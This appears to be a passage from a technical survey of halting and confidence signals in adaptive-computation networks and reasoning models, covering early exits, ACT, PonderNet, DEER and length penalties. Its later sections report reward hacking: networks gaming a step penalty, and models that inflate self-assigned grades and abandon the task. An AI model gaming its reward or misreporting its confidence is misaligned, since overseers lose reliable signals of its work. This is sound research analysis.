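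At the second-to-last exit, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 70.9%. The standard network had been confident about many images it got wrong. The repaired network was uncertain about them, so a threshold would send them on to the next stage. Accuracy and calibration improved on three image collections. But averaging the exits changes the answers as well as the confidence, so these results do not isolate the effect of better calibration.

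Mofakhami and colleagues convert each layer's confidence into a measured accuracy, without changing the confidence itself. For each layer, they sort held-out images by confidence and record how often the layer was right at each level. The network then stops when the accuracy recorded for its current confidence reaches the target. If answers at layer 5 with a confidence near 0.8 were right only 60% of the time, the rule treats 0.8 at that layer as 0.6.

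This also allows every layer to use the same threshold. Tuning a separate threshold for each of eight layers, with ten candidate values per layer, would mean searching 100 million combinations. With the translated signal, a large MSDNet that could exit early was more accurate than a small one that always ran to the end, while using the same amount of computation or less. The large network scored 73.1% against 71.2% on CIFAR-100, and 72.1% against 70.7% on the much larger ImageNet.

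However, each layer's record comes from all the held-out images, including those that would already have stopped at an earlier layer. The images still running may be harder, as with the 100 inputs above, and accuracy at the exit can then fall below the target. Methods that control the error rate of the whole stopping rule avoid this problem.

### Whether calibration is the right target

Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that better calibration does not necessarily make a network better at deciding when to stop. They start with "futile" inputs, which no exit can classify correctly. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that every exit in a calibrated twelve-layer network gives its label a confidence of 0.3. The confidence never reaches the threshold, so the network runs all twelve layers and returns an answer no better than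 its first.

They also prove that early exits would be pointless if every exit were perfectly calibrated for each individual input. Every exit would then report the true probabilities, so all the exits would agree and the first would be enough. An early-exit network is therefore useful only if its exits are miscalibrated for individual inputs in different ways.

Calibration in practice is weaker, because it concerns averages over groups of inputs, such as all the photographs with a confidence near 0.70. Kubaty and colleagues show that such calibration does not guarantee that later exits improve on earlier ones, unless each exit subdivides the previous exit's groups. Suppose layer 5 reports 0.70 for a group of photographs and is right on 70% of them. Layer 12 splits the group in half, reports 0.95 for one half and 0.45 for the other, and is calibrated on both. The expected Brier loss falls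 from 0.21 to about 0.15, so the extra layers were worth running for this group. If layer 12 instead sorted the photographs in a way unrelated to layer 5's groups, it could lose the information in those groups and still have a calibration error of zero.

The researchers propose a different target, early-exit failure prediction. The signal should be high if the current answer is right or if later exits would not correct it. They adjusted trained networks towards this target and, on several benchmarks, got better accuracy than with calibrated exits for the same computation. Networks that scored higher on failure prediction also performed better overall, but calibration metrics did not reflect these differences.

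This target is close to the halting value in the two-step case, and it would similarly mislead anyone who read it as confidence. The argument therefore counts against using calibration to measure how well a network stops, but calibration is just as important for a number that people read as the chance of being right. A tester looking for distortion first has to find out whether the signal is meant to decide when the network stops or to report its chance of being right.

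### Agreement and confidence in reasoning models

Designers can avoid confidence scores in reasoning models by asking the model for its current answer at intervals and stopping when the answer stays the same. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 such rules. The rules differed in the number of recent answers compared, the number that had to agree, the interval between answers and the earliest point at which the model could stop. The researchers generated every chain of thought in full before testing the rules, so no rule could change the reasoning it was tested on. They used two models and three sets of competition mathematics problems, with three runs of each.

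Before the evaluation, they set three gates for a rule to pass and recorded them in their own repository rather than with an outside registry. The strictest gate allowed a rule to lose at most 1 point of accuracy and required it to save at least 10% of the tokens. The loosest allowed a loss of up to 3.5 points and required a saving of at least 30%. Each gate also required savings in most of the 18 combinations of model, problem set and run.

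None of the 3,520 rules passed any gate. Only 40 rules kept the loss within 1 point, and the best of them saved 0.2% of the tokens. Saving 10% meant losing at least 2.7 points. The result depends somewhat on the scoring, which gave small problem sets the same weight as large ones. When the researchers weighted all problems equally, the best rule that kept the loss within 1 point saved 9.1%, still below the gate.

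The rules failed because a model made to answer before it is ready often gives a placeholder, and can repeat it many times. On one trigonometry problem, the model answered 0 at the first 27 checks and later reached the correct answer, −24/25. In 1,500 chains from one model, Mo and colleagues found the first point at which three answers in a row agreed. Those answers were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the finished chains. The wording of the question also mattered, since two wordings at the same point in the first tenth of a chain got different answers 54% of the time.

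Repeated checks on one chain of thought share most of their text, so they often share the same error. Averaging them therefore helps less than it does in the coin-flip example, where each reading has an independent error.

DEER, which stops on the model's confidence in a trial answer, passed all three gates in the same tests. With a threshold of 0.995, it lost 0.33 points and saved 28% of the tokens. It also passed on two models held out of the selection.

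DEER differs from the agreement rules both in what it measures and in where it checks, so Mo and colleagues varied the two separately. They compared the largest savings possible with a loss of at most 1 point:

| Signal | Checks at fixed intervals | Checks at "Wait" and similar words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between answers | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Confidence in the trial answer | 13.9% | 28.3% |

Confidence was the better signal in both places, but where it was checked also mattered. Checking DEER's signal at fixed intervals would save 13.9% of the tokens, instead of the 28.3% saved by checking where DEER does.

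### Why the results for DEER disagree

Hosseini and colleagues got much worse results with DEER, which they used as a comparison for their own training method. With a threshold of 0.95, the average accuracy of Nemotron-Nano-8B over five benchmarks fell from 64.1% to 48.7%, and that of Qwen3-4B fell from 69.4% to 49.8%. The largest losses were on programming. Nemotron's accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, fell from 89.7% to 47.1%. By contrast, Yang and colleagues, who designed DEER, report average gains of 0.3% to 5.0% over 11 models and 10 benchmarks in the 2026 version of their paper.

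The losses show how overconfident the signal was. Hosseini and colleagues applied DEER to stored chains of thought, so a question kept its original answer if the rule never fired. Every lost point therefore comes from a wrong answer that DEER accepted at a confidence of at least 0.95. If the signal were calibrated, DEER would accept a wrong answer on at most 5 questions in 100, but on HumanEval it did so on at least 42 in 100 for both Nemotron and Qwen3-4B. Nemotron lost less than 3 points on the two mathematics benchmarks, which is compatible with a calibrated signal.

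Much of the disagreement comes from the threshold. The settings that passed Mo and colleagues' gates used thresholds between 0.97 and 0.995. In the same tests, a threshold of 0.95 lost 5.9 points, enough to fail every gate, and 0.90 lost 11.4. Hosseini and colleagues also tried 0.98, which recovered some of the accuracy, but Qwen3-4B still lost 12.7 points on average.

The programming results have a more specific cause. DEER computes its confidence on at most the first 50 tokens of a trial program, which often hold little more than imports and a function's name, so a high score is weak evidence about the rest of the program. Hosseini and colleagues also returned the trial program as the answer, whereas in the original method the model writes a new conclusion after it stops reasoning. Using the original method, Yang and colleagues reported 65% shorter outputs on programming tasks with a gain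 of 2.1 points.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that DEER's designers noticed Qwen3 models were overconfident and added a condition for them. After its trial answer, the model must also produce the marker that ends its reasoning. Xiang and colleagues removed each condition in turn on 500 competition problems. The rule that used confidence alone had the lowest accuracy, below the rule that used the marker alone. Hosseini and colleagues describe no such condition in their version, which may be why Qwen3-4B lost 19 points on AIME problems while Nemotron lost 3.

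| Test of DEER | Models | Rule for stopping | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, first version | Four distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Confidence above 0.95 | +1.7 to +5.7 | −31% to −43% |
| Xiang and colleagues | Three Qwen3 models | Confidence and end marker | −1.4 to −2.6 | −23% to −30% |
| Mo and colleagues | One distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one Qwen3 | Confidence above 0.995 | −0.3 | −28% |
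| Mo and colleagues | The same two | Confidence above 0.95 | −5.9 | −35% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Nemotron, Gemma, Qwen3 and gpt-oss | Confidence of at least 0.95 | −1.6 to −19.6 | −2.5% to −55% |

gpt-oss-20b has the smallest loss in the last row, but the rule almost never triggered on that model outside programming. A threshold can therefore look safe on a model because it rarely triggers.

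None of these models was trained with a compute penalty on DEER's signal, yet the same threshold was harmless on one and lowered another's score by 20 points. An engineer who finds many confident but wrong exits after training a model with such a penalty needs the same measurement from before the training to distinguish distortion from ordinary variation between models and tasks.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes confidence more reliable

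Kim and colleagues stopped three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models when their stated confidence reached "Almost certain". Average accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points, and the reasoning became 19% to 24% shorter. On the same models, DEER raised accuracy by 0.7 points for QwQ-32B and 1.5 points for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but lowered it by 1.5 points for Qwen3-32B. Kim and colleagues conclude that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason have more reliable confidence than standard language models.

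The evidence for that comparison is thin. Part of it comes from one standard model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost much more accuracy when the researchers used its stated confidence to decide when to stop it. That model is less than a quarter the size of the others. It also has no separate reasoning phase, so when the researchers interrupted it, it often answered immediately instead of drawing its reasoning together. The other evidence is the modest correlation between stated and probability-based confidence, which doesn't show how well either one predicts correct answers.

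Model size could explain part of the difference. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) used confidence to decide whether a model should reason step by step at all, and found that larger models benefited more, though results varied between tasks.

A signal can be more reliable than another and still be overconfident. Kim and colleagues found that the stated confidence of their reasoning models clustered in the top few steps of the scale. Lowering the threshold from "Highly likely" to "Very good chance" changed the average length of the reasoning by less than 2%. Xiang and colleagues found the same clustering when they had models score, from 0 to 100, whether their reasoning was sufficient. The best threshold was 100, and accuracy dropped significantly at low thresholds.

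## What happens when training charges the network for computing

The networks in the previous section became overconfident without any reward for stopping early. Under arrangement B, the training objective penalizes each step of computation, so a higher stopping signal can lower the loss even if the answer stays the same. The best-known penalty of this kind comes from *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, whose method is usually called ACT.

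### The charge in Adaptive Computation Time

A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and keeps a running state. ACT lets the network update that state several times before moving to the next piece. After each update, the halting unit outputs a score *h* between 0 and 1. The network adds up these scores and stops at the first step *N* where the total reaches 0.99. The remainder *R* is 1 minus the sum of the scores from all steps before *N*.

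The network then outputs a weighted average of the answers from all *N* steps. Each step's weight is its score, except that the last step's weight is *R*, which makes the weights add up to 1. The charge, or ponder cost, is *N* + *R*, and γ sets its weight:

> total loss = task loss + γ × (*N* + *R*).

Suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The running totals are 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2, so the network stops at step 3. The remainder is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the ponder cost is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. If the first score were 0.6 instead, the total would reach 1.0 at step 2, the remainder would be 0.4, and the ponder cost would be 2.4. The ponder cost would fall by 0.9 even though none of the answers had improved.

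Whether the change lowers the total loss depends on how good the answer is at each step. Suppose the three steps give the right label probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The weighted average is 0.66 with the original scores and 0.54 with the higher first score, because the network never reaches its best answer. The cross-entropy loss rises by 0.20, so the change lowers the total loss only if γ is above about 0.22. If all three steps had given the right label 0.9, the cross-entropy loss would not have risen, and the change would have lowered the total loss for any positive γ.

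### The jump that training ignores

Most of the 0.9 reduction in ponder cost comes in a single drop. As the first score rises from 0.3 toward 0.59, the remainder shrinks and the ponder cost falls gradually to 3.01. At 0.59, the first two scores add up to 0.99, so the network skips its third step and the ponder cost drops to 2.41.

ACT's training procedure ignores these jumps because it treats *N* as fixed and follows only the slope of *R*. The charge therefore pushes every score except the last one upwards with the same force, γ. The task loss pushes back if the early answer is worse than the last one. In the example, that opposing force on the first score is 0.61. For any γ between 0.22 and 0.61, the objective rewards a first score of 0.6, but gradient descent starting from 0.3 lowers the score.

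Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, removed the discontinuity. They treated the number of steps as random and gave it a prior, a distribution set before the network sees the input, in which each further step is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. Training uses log probabilities, so this factor becomes a constant penalty per step. To make the objective smooth, they replaced each random decision to stop with a number that is usually close to 0 or 1.

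On image classifiers, this method matched ACT's trade-off between speed and accuracy. It also allowed a simpler rule after training: stop as soon as the halting probability exceeds 0.5. Networks trained with ACT performed worse under that rule, probably because an ACT score sets a weight in an average, so 0.5 has no special meaning as a chance of stopping.

### A charge that training got around

*N* is the number of steps the network actually takes. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* also reports the results of penalizing the expected number of steps, calculated by treating each score as the chance of stopping at that step. Networks trained this way ran many steps while keeping the expected number low.

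Networks charged for their expected number of steps set the first score just below the stopping threshold, kept the next scores at zero and ended with a high one. With scores of 0.98, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, for example, the expected number of steps is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 6 = 1.10, but the network runs six. The last output gets a weight of only 0.02 in the average, so the networks made it large enough to dominate. Figurnov and colleagues describe the same behavior in deep image networks.

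This is the clearest case of distortion in a halting unit. The first score indicates that the network is almost certain to stop, but training made it high because a high score lowered the charge for computing. The distorted score also let the network compute for longer, so a tester who looks only for networks that stop too soon would miss the distortion.

### Choosing the weight of the charge

The designer has to choose γ by hand, and the results are sensitive to it. In one of the original ACT experiments, networks had to decide whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd or even number of ones. Without ACT, the mean error was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a γ of 0.03 or less, it was below 5%, but the number of steps still varied widely between networks that solved the task.

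Timing probably explains part of this sensitivity. At the start of training, the answers are equally poor at every step, so extra steps bring no gain and nothing counteracts the penalty for computing, which pushes the scores up. A network that learns to stop after one step then gets little training in using the later ones.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, found that ACT solved the task for only a few values of γ, with large differences between random starting points. Their own method replaces the charge with a prior over stopping times. At each step the halting unit outputs the chance of stopping now, given that the network has not stopped yet. The objective has two terms. One is the task loss averaged over the possible stopping steps. The other, with weight β, measures how far the network's distribution of stopping times lies from a chosen one, in which the chance of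 stopping is the same number *g* at every step. This second term is called a KL divergence, and apart from the cap on the number of steps it works out as

> KL = (expected steps − 1) × log(1/(1 − *g*)) + log(1/*g*) − entropy of the stopping time.

The formula still penalizes each step, by 0.22β when *g* = 0.2. The new entropy term rewards the network for spreading out its stopping times. The KL would be 1.61 for a network that always stopped at step 1, 2.50 for one that always stopped at step 5, and zero for one that matched the prior.

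PonderNet also computes the loss separately for each step's answer instead of for an average of the answers. Enlarging the last output therefore doesn't help, because if the network has a 98% chance of stopping at step 1, the loss of its first answer gets a weight of 98%.

On the odd-or-even task, PonderNet failed only with *g* = 0.9, which gives a prior mean of about one step. With a prior mean of ten steps, it settled at about three. When trained on shorter problems and tested on longer ones, it was almost perfectly accurate and increased its steps to five, while ACT did no better than chance.

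### When a halting score can be false

A halting score in ACT or PonderNet sets the chance of stopping or the weight of a step. A poor score can waste computation or stop the network too soon, but it misleads only if someone reads it as confidence in the answer. As in the earlier case of the hopeless question, a score of 0.95 may mean only that further steps would not help.

*CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes a small language model that compares a "halt" score with a "continue" score after each round of reasoning. When the model is in use, its designers add 0.35 to the halt score so that the model stops earlier. This only shifts the stopping threshold, whereas adding 0.35 to every statement of confidence would make all of them false.

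Some designers train the halting signal to predict whether the answer is right, so its accuracy can be checked. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network that works on puzzles in repeated rounds. After each round, a small halting head estimates the value of stopping and the value of continuing. The reward for stopping is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the halt value therefore approximates the expected quality of the current answer. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the loss adds the error of the answer to a cross-entropy score on the two estimates, with no penalty for the number of rounds.

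These networks are still described as using ACT, but their training no longer penalizes computation. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model therefore belongs with arrangement A, as does its smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, which is Jolicoeur-Martineau's Sudoku network.

| Network | What training compares the halting signal with | Charge per step | Can the signal be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
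| ACT | Nothing | γ | Only if read as confidence |
| PonderNet | A prior that favors early stopping | β × log(1/(1 − *g*)) | Only if read as confidence |
| Ouro | A prior that treats all depths alike | None | Only if read as confidence |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, Tiny Recursive Model | Whether the answer is right | None | Yes |

### How reliable the halting signals are

The signals trained on correctness have done fairly well. *Speed is Confidence* (2026) ran 12 copies of a Tiny Recursive Model in parallel on each puzzle. When any copy stopped at the first step, the answer was right 99.2% of the time. On puzzles that needed eight steps or more, accuracy fell to 78%, so a late stop is less reliable than an early one.

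In the same source, the signal's correlation with correctness rose from 0.76 to 1.00 during training, while puzzle accuracy rose from 10% to 85% and the average stopping step fell from 15.0 to 4.4. The network learned to stop sooner without a penalty for computing, because it reached correct answers sooner.

*A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) tested the halting heads of both networks after compressing the weights. Using the head took 8.15 steps and gained 1.23 points on average over running all 16. A rule that stopped when the network's state had almost stopped changing took 6.04 steps but lost 0.36 points. Part of the head's gain came from keeping correct answers that later steps would have made wrong. These results come from puzzles with one checkable answer, where correctness is easy to supply as a training target. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a critique, points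 out that the standard evaluation of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model doesn't use the signal and runs every puzzle for the full number of rounds.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of language models that pass each token through the same layers up to four times. An exit gate assigns each pass a probability of being the last. The objective resembles PonderNet's, but the prior treats all four depths as equally likely. This removes the charge per step but keeps the reward for spreading probability across depths. The uniform prior is meant to make exits depend on the difficulty of the token rather than on a general preference for less computation.

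Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found that when a token exited hardly depended on its difficulty. Nearly all tokens left after the second or third pass, depending on the threshold, and most left at the same depth as their neighbor. Without the spreading term, the gate puts all its weight on the last pass, which predicts best. The term pushes every token equally to spread its exit probability over the four depths, whether the token is a comma or the result of a calculation.

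Their remedy applies the prior to the average over all tokens in a training batch. Half of the tokens could then exit after pass 1 or 2 and the other half after pass 3 or 4, with the average still matching the prior. In small models they trained from scratch, this made the exit depths vary with difficulty.

The original gate is still somewhat useful. Ouro's own code ran all four passes for every token, because later tokens need stored results at every depth. Mishra and colleagues let later tokens use the deepest result available, so stopping early could save computation. On six benchmarks, one Ouro model scored 48.9% on average with two passes for every token and 58.4% when the gate allowed an average of 2.24. The gate's advantage over a fixed limit shrank at higher depths, where the model scored 62.3% with an average of 2.83 passes and 61.8% with a fixed three. *Depth-adaptive Inference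 of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reported a more favorable result: on school mathematics problems, Ouro's gate beat a fixed depth at every average number of passes.

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, explain why such gates are hard to judge. The gate determines when the network stops and, during training, how much the answer at each depth counts in the loss. If it puts little weight on pass 2, the network gets little training there, which makes stopping at pass 2 a poor choice.

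To separate the two effects, the researchers trained small looping networks on arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations. Some networks had a learned gate. Others had fixed weights for each depth and no gate, and after training the researchers added a threshold on entropy or on the largest probability. These thresholds often matched or beat the learned gates. New gates fitted to frozen networks showed that the problem came mainly from the states that joint training had produced, and less from the gates. On the released Ouro models, the original gates were competitive but not always the best.

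This weakens the case for training the stopping signal together with the network, and some designers separate the two. *RecurTrace* (2026) trains its halting head on a frozen model and requires at least two passes, so that the head cannot collapse to stopping after one. Yu and Hwang (2026), in *Scale-Consistent State-Space Dynamics via Fractal of Stationary Transformations*, argue that halting objectives often compete with the main task, and they block the halting signal's gradients from reaching the main network.

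### Length penalties in reasoning models

A reasoning model usually has no halting unit. It stops reasoning when it produces an end marker, so the probability of that marker serves the same function. Developers who want shorter reasoning often subtract a per-token penalty from the reward in reinforcement learning.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, argue that any fixed penalty stops the reasoning before accuracy peaks. Let Acc(*L*) be the accuracy after *L* tokens. It rises up to some length *L*\* and is flat from there. With a price γ per token, training maximizes

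> Acc(*L*) − γ*L*,

and the best length is where one more token adds exactly γ to accuracy. At *L*\* another token adds nothing, so the best length must be shorter.

Suppose accuracy rises from 40% with no reasoning to 80% at 2,000 tokens along the curve 0.8 − 0.4(1 − *L*/2000)², where *L* is the number of reasoning tokens. With a training penalty of 0.0001 per token, the best length is 1,500 tokens and accuracy is 77.5%. Doubling the penalty reduces the best length to 1,000 tokens and accuracy to 70%. The smaller penalty cuts token use by a quarter and lowers accuracy by 2.5 points, which many operators would accept.

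The argument depends on accuracy leveling off gradually as the chain gets longer. If accuracy rose in a straight line to 2,000 tokens and then stopped rising, any penalty per token smaller than the slope of that line would leave the best length at 2,000. Accuracy on a single question often follows a pattern closer to this, because the chance of a right answer jumps when the model finds the missing step. A modest penalty then changes nothing on an easy question but makes the model give up on one that needs a very long chain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *ESTAR* that length penalties can cause too little reasoning on hard cases.

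Liu and colleagues propose an incentive on reasoning length that changes during training. While accuracy is improving, longer reasoning on wrong answers earns a bonus, and once accuracy levels off, a growing penalty replaces the bonus. By their equations, the final length still satisfies the same condition with the final penalty, so it also falls short of *L*\*. Any advantage over a fixed penalty must come from what the model learns before the penalty starts.

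In all these cases the penalty makes the model use fewer tokens and answer less accurately. That trade may or may not be worthwhile, but it does not make any signal false. A model that stops at 1,500 tokens, is right 77.5% of the time and reports 77.5% confidence is calibrated. The penalty creates an incentive to distort only if the reported number also triggers the stop and the reduction in the token penalty outweighs the penalty for a false report.

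The measured trade-off between reasoning length and accuracy varies between methods. In tests by Wang and colleagues, training with a length penalty shortened a model's reasoning by a factor of 1.4, and the model kept 97.0% of its original accuracy. Their own method shortened the reasoning by a factor of 3.7, from 4,799 tokens to 1,290, and kept 98.9%. It trains the model to propose stopping points and rewards it for stopping early only if the answer at that point is right. In use, a separate classifier must also approve each stop. Much of the reasoning could be cut because in 71% of the chains on one set of mathematics problems, the answer halfway through already matched the final one.

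### Early commitment without any charge

A model can settle on an answer too early even if training never penalizes length. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measured this by cutting each chain of thought at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they had the model answer several times and recorded how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. If the match rate rises gradually, the reasoning contributes to the answer. If it is high from the start, the model settled on its answer before reasoning, which the researchers call premature confidence.

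Their confidence measures agreement with the model's own final answer, so it can be high when the answer is wrong. To sort the chains, they computed a rank correlation between this share and the position in the chain, and counted a chain as premature if the correlation was below 0.4. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, so a share that rose steadily from 92% to 100% would count as gradual, although the model had nearly settled on its answer at the start. A second measure, which does respond to the level, sorted more than 87% of the chains the same way.

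An external model then searched the chains for logical flaws. Two 32-billion-parameter models answered questions from four benchmarks, with these average numbers of flaws per chain:

| Benchmark | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (commonsense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (long stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

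The difference is large on CSQA and small on GPQA and MuSR. On MuSR the order reversed at some other cut-offs. The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. When asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing, one model wrote that murder leads to jail rather than preventing it, then chose "go to jail".

To see how premature confidence develops, Gai and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 467, 55 and 524 make 936 as (467 + 524) − 55. The reward was 1 for a correct equation and 0 otherwise, regardless of length. At some points in training, the model nevertheless stopped writing any reasoning and produced only an equation.

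The researchers told one such version of the model to explain its thinking. It got 59% of 100 problems right, compared with 98% for a version that had kept its reasoning, and its explanations contained 169 flaws, compared with 2. The result shows that the written reasoning no longer supported the answer. The 59% is not the silent version's usual accuracy, because the instruction forced it to do something that training had dropped, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost by falling silent.

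So a reward for right answers alone was enough to produce the effect. The algorithm may have contributed by averaging each update over the length of the response, which reinforces each token of a short right answer more strongly than each token of a long one. Gai and colleagues' explanation is instead that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does, and on hard problems the model rarely produces a sound chain of reasoning that builds gradually to the answer. Larger models also showed more premature confidence before any reinforcement learning.

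### A reward for gradual confidence

To counter premature confidence, Gai and colleagues changed the reward. During training they cut each chain at six points and measured the share of correct answers the model gave at each. They multiplied the six shares by the weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, added up the results and subtracted a multiple of the sum from the reward. A chain with shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 has a sum of −0.65, which raises its reward. A chain with a share of 0.95 at every point has a sum of zero, which leaves its reward unchanged.

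On a hard version of Countdown, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 61.1%, and the share of chains with a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of the improvement came from partial credit, since a chain with a wrong final answer could still earn some reward for passing through the right one. When the researchers applied the new term only to chains with a right final answer, accuracy still rose by 24 points. The gains were 2.2 points on an easier version of Countdown and 2.9 to 5.8 points on science questions.

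The new objective includes confidence in the reward, however, so it can reward distortion in the opposite direction. Suppose a model already knows the answer and would give it correctly at all six points, making the sum zero. If it wrote its chain so that the first three trial answers came out wrong, the sum would be −0.9 and the reward would rise, even though the final answer was the same. On easy questions, the objective therefore favors low early confidence in answers the model already has, and better accuracy on hard problems doesn't rule this out.

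### Shorter reasoning from learning to predict confidence

Premature confidence appeared without a charge for computing, and shorter reasoning can appear without one too. An example is ConfSFT, the confidence-prediction training of Hosseini and colleagues. At up to 32 points in each chain, they rounded the model's probability for its trial answer up to the next even percentage and trained the model to write that number. The loss covered only the number. After training, the models reasoned as usual, without stating confidence or using a stopping rule.

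Averaged over five benchmarks, the four models used 10.3% to 19.2% fewer tokens. Their accuracy changed by −0.7 to +1.1 points, within statistical uncertainty. On the same benchmarks, a method that trains with a length penalty saved 5.5% on one model and 1.8% on another, compared with 11.1% and 10.3% for ConfSFT. The training problems all came from mathematics competitions, but the savings carried over to science and programming.

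Fine-tuning can shorten a model's output for incidental reasons, so Hosseini and colleagues repeated the training with other targets. In the most informative control, they shuffled the confidence numbers among the training examples. Each number appeared as often as before but no longer matched the reasoning that preceded it.

| Training target | Change in tokens, Gemma | Change in tokens, Nemotron |
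|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| The same numbers, shuffled | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| Position in the chain | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer was right | +5.9% | −2.9% |

Shuffling the numbers eliminated the saving, so the saving depended on the match between each number and its place in the reasoning. Predicting the position in the chain worked on only one of the two models, as did predicting whether the trial answer was right. These comparisons used only 30 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each, so the smaller differences may be noise.

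The researchers compute the targets before each round of training, so the model can lower its loss only by predicting them better. But the target is the model's own probability, not its success rate. A model that gives its trial answers a probability of 0.95 when 70% of them are right would learn to write 96%, which is a perfect prediction under this loss.

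## What happens when training rewards confidence itself

Unlike the training that Hosseini and colleagues used, arrangement C rewards confidence itself, so it pushes the signal up directly. Most experiments on it have no stopping rule. The models write full answers, and the researchers then compare the confidence with the results. These experiments can show how far a reward moves the signal and what else changes, but not how often a given threshold would then stop a network too soon. One reason is that the rewarded number usually covers a whole response, while a rule like DEER's uses the probability of a short trial answer. The experiments also don't reproduce the two-step case, where the stopping point determines which answer training grades.

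### Models that grade their own answers

Africa and Ting, from the UK AI Security Institute and Ateneo de Manila University, isolated the effect of the reward by training models under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What the reward is |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of quality |
| Honest | Yes | An outside measure of quality |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

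The experiments used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and the one-sentence news summaries described earlier. Each run lasted 500 rounds. The measure of distortion is grade inflation, the average grade minus the average measured quality.

On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, so the models overrated their summaries even when the grade did not affect their reward. Part of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because the outside measure, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary that uses different words scores low. That mismatch is the same in both conditions, so subtracting one figure from the other cancels it and leaves about 0.37 as the effect of the reward.

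The 0.37 reflects both higher grades and lower quality. If quality in the Honest condition was close to the Control condition's 0.20, the average grade there was about 0.75. In the Selfgrade condition, the average grade was 0.95 and quality was 0.05, so grades rose by about 0.20 and quality fell by about 0.15. The fall in quality makes sense because the Selfgrade reward doesn't depend on the summary.

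Inflation also depended on the task. Selfgrade inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20, and in the Honest condition inflation was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. The name "Honest" is slightly misleading because that condition's reward includes no term for the grade's accuracy.

Africa and Ting also prove a lemma about when manipulation is the best policy. Suppose that one action brings the full reward of 1 in every situation, and that working on the task brings at most 0.8 on average. Then the first action is better, however much or little the future counts. An agent that works on the task for one round loses at least 0.2 on average in that round, and it can't make up the loss later because no later round can bring more than 1.

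The proof is short because it assumes that the manipulation is always available, carries no penalty and never fails. Self-grading meets these assumptions by design. But the lemma doesn't establish how quickly training leads the model to give itself high grades, or whether the model then stops doing the task. A model that gives itself a 1 earns the same reward whether its answer is good or bad. Llama mostly abandoned the task, while Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 and still inflated its grades. Adding a penalty for computation to such a system would favor the bad answer, since a good answer takes more computation and earns no extra reward.

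### Rewards computed from the model's own probabilities

Rewarding a model's confidence appeals to developers because confidence costs almost nothing to measure. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers, and correct answers are expensive to collect. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five confidence rewards on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems.

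| Reward | What it measures | How it can rise without a better answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Whether an answer matches the most common of several samples | All samples agree on a wrong answer | Gradual degradation |
| Self-certainty | How far the probabilities for the next token are from uniform | Unlikely tokens become even less likely | Gradual degradation |
| Probability | The product of the probabilities of all tokens written | The response gets shorter | Length collapse |
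| Token-level entropy | How concentrated the probabilities for the next token are, on average | The response repeats itself | Repetition collapse |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The average log probability of the tokens written | The response repeats itself | Repetition collapse |

A reward on the product of token probabilities favors short responses whatever they contain. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.12 for twenty. Averaging the log probabilities removes that problem but rewards repetition. If a response of 50 tokens has an average log probability of −0.5, adding 50 tokens of a repeated phrase that the model predicts almost perfectly raises the average to about −0.25, although it adds no new content.

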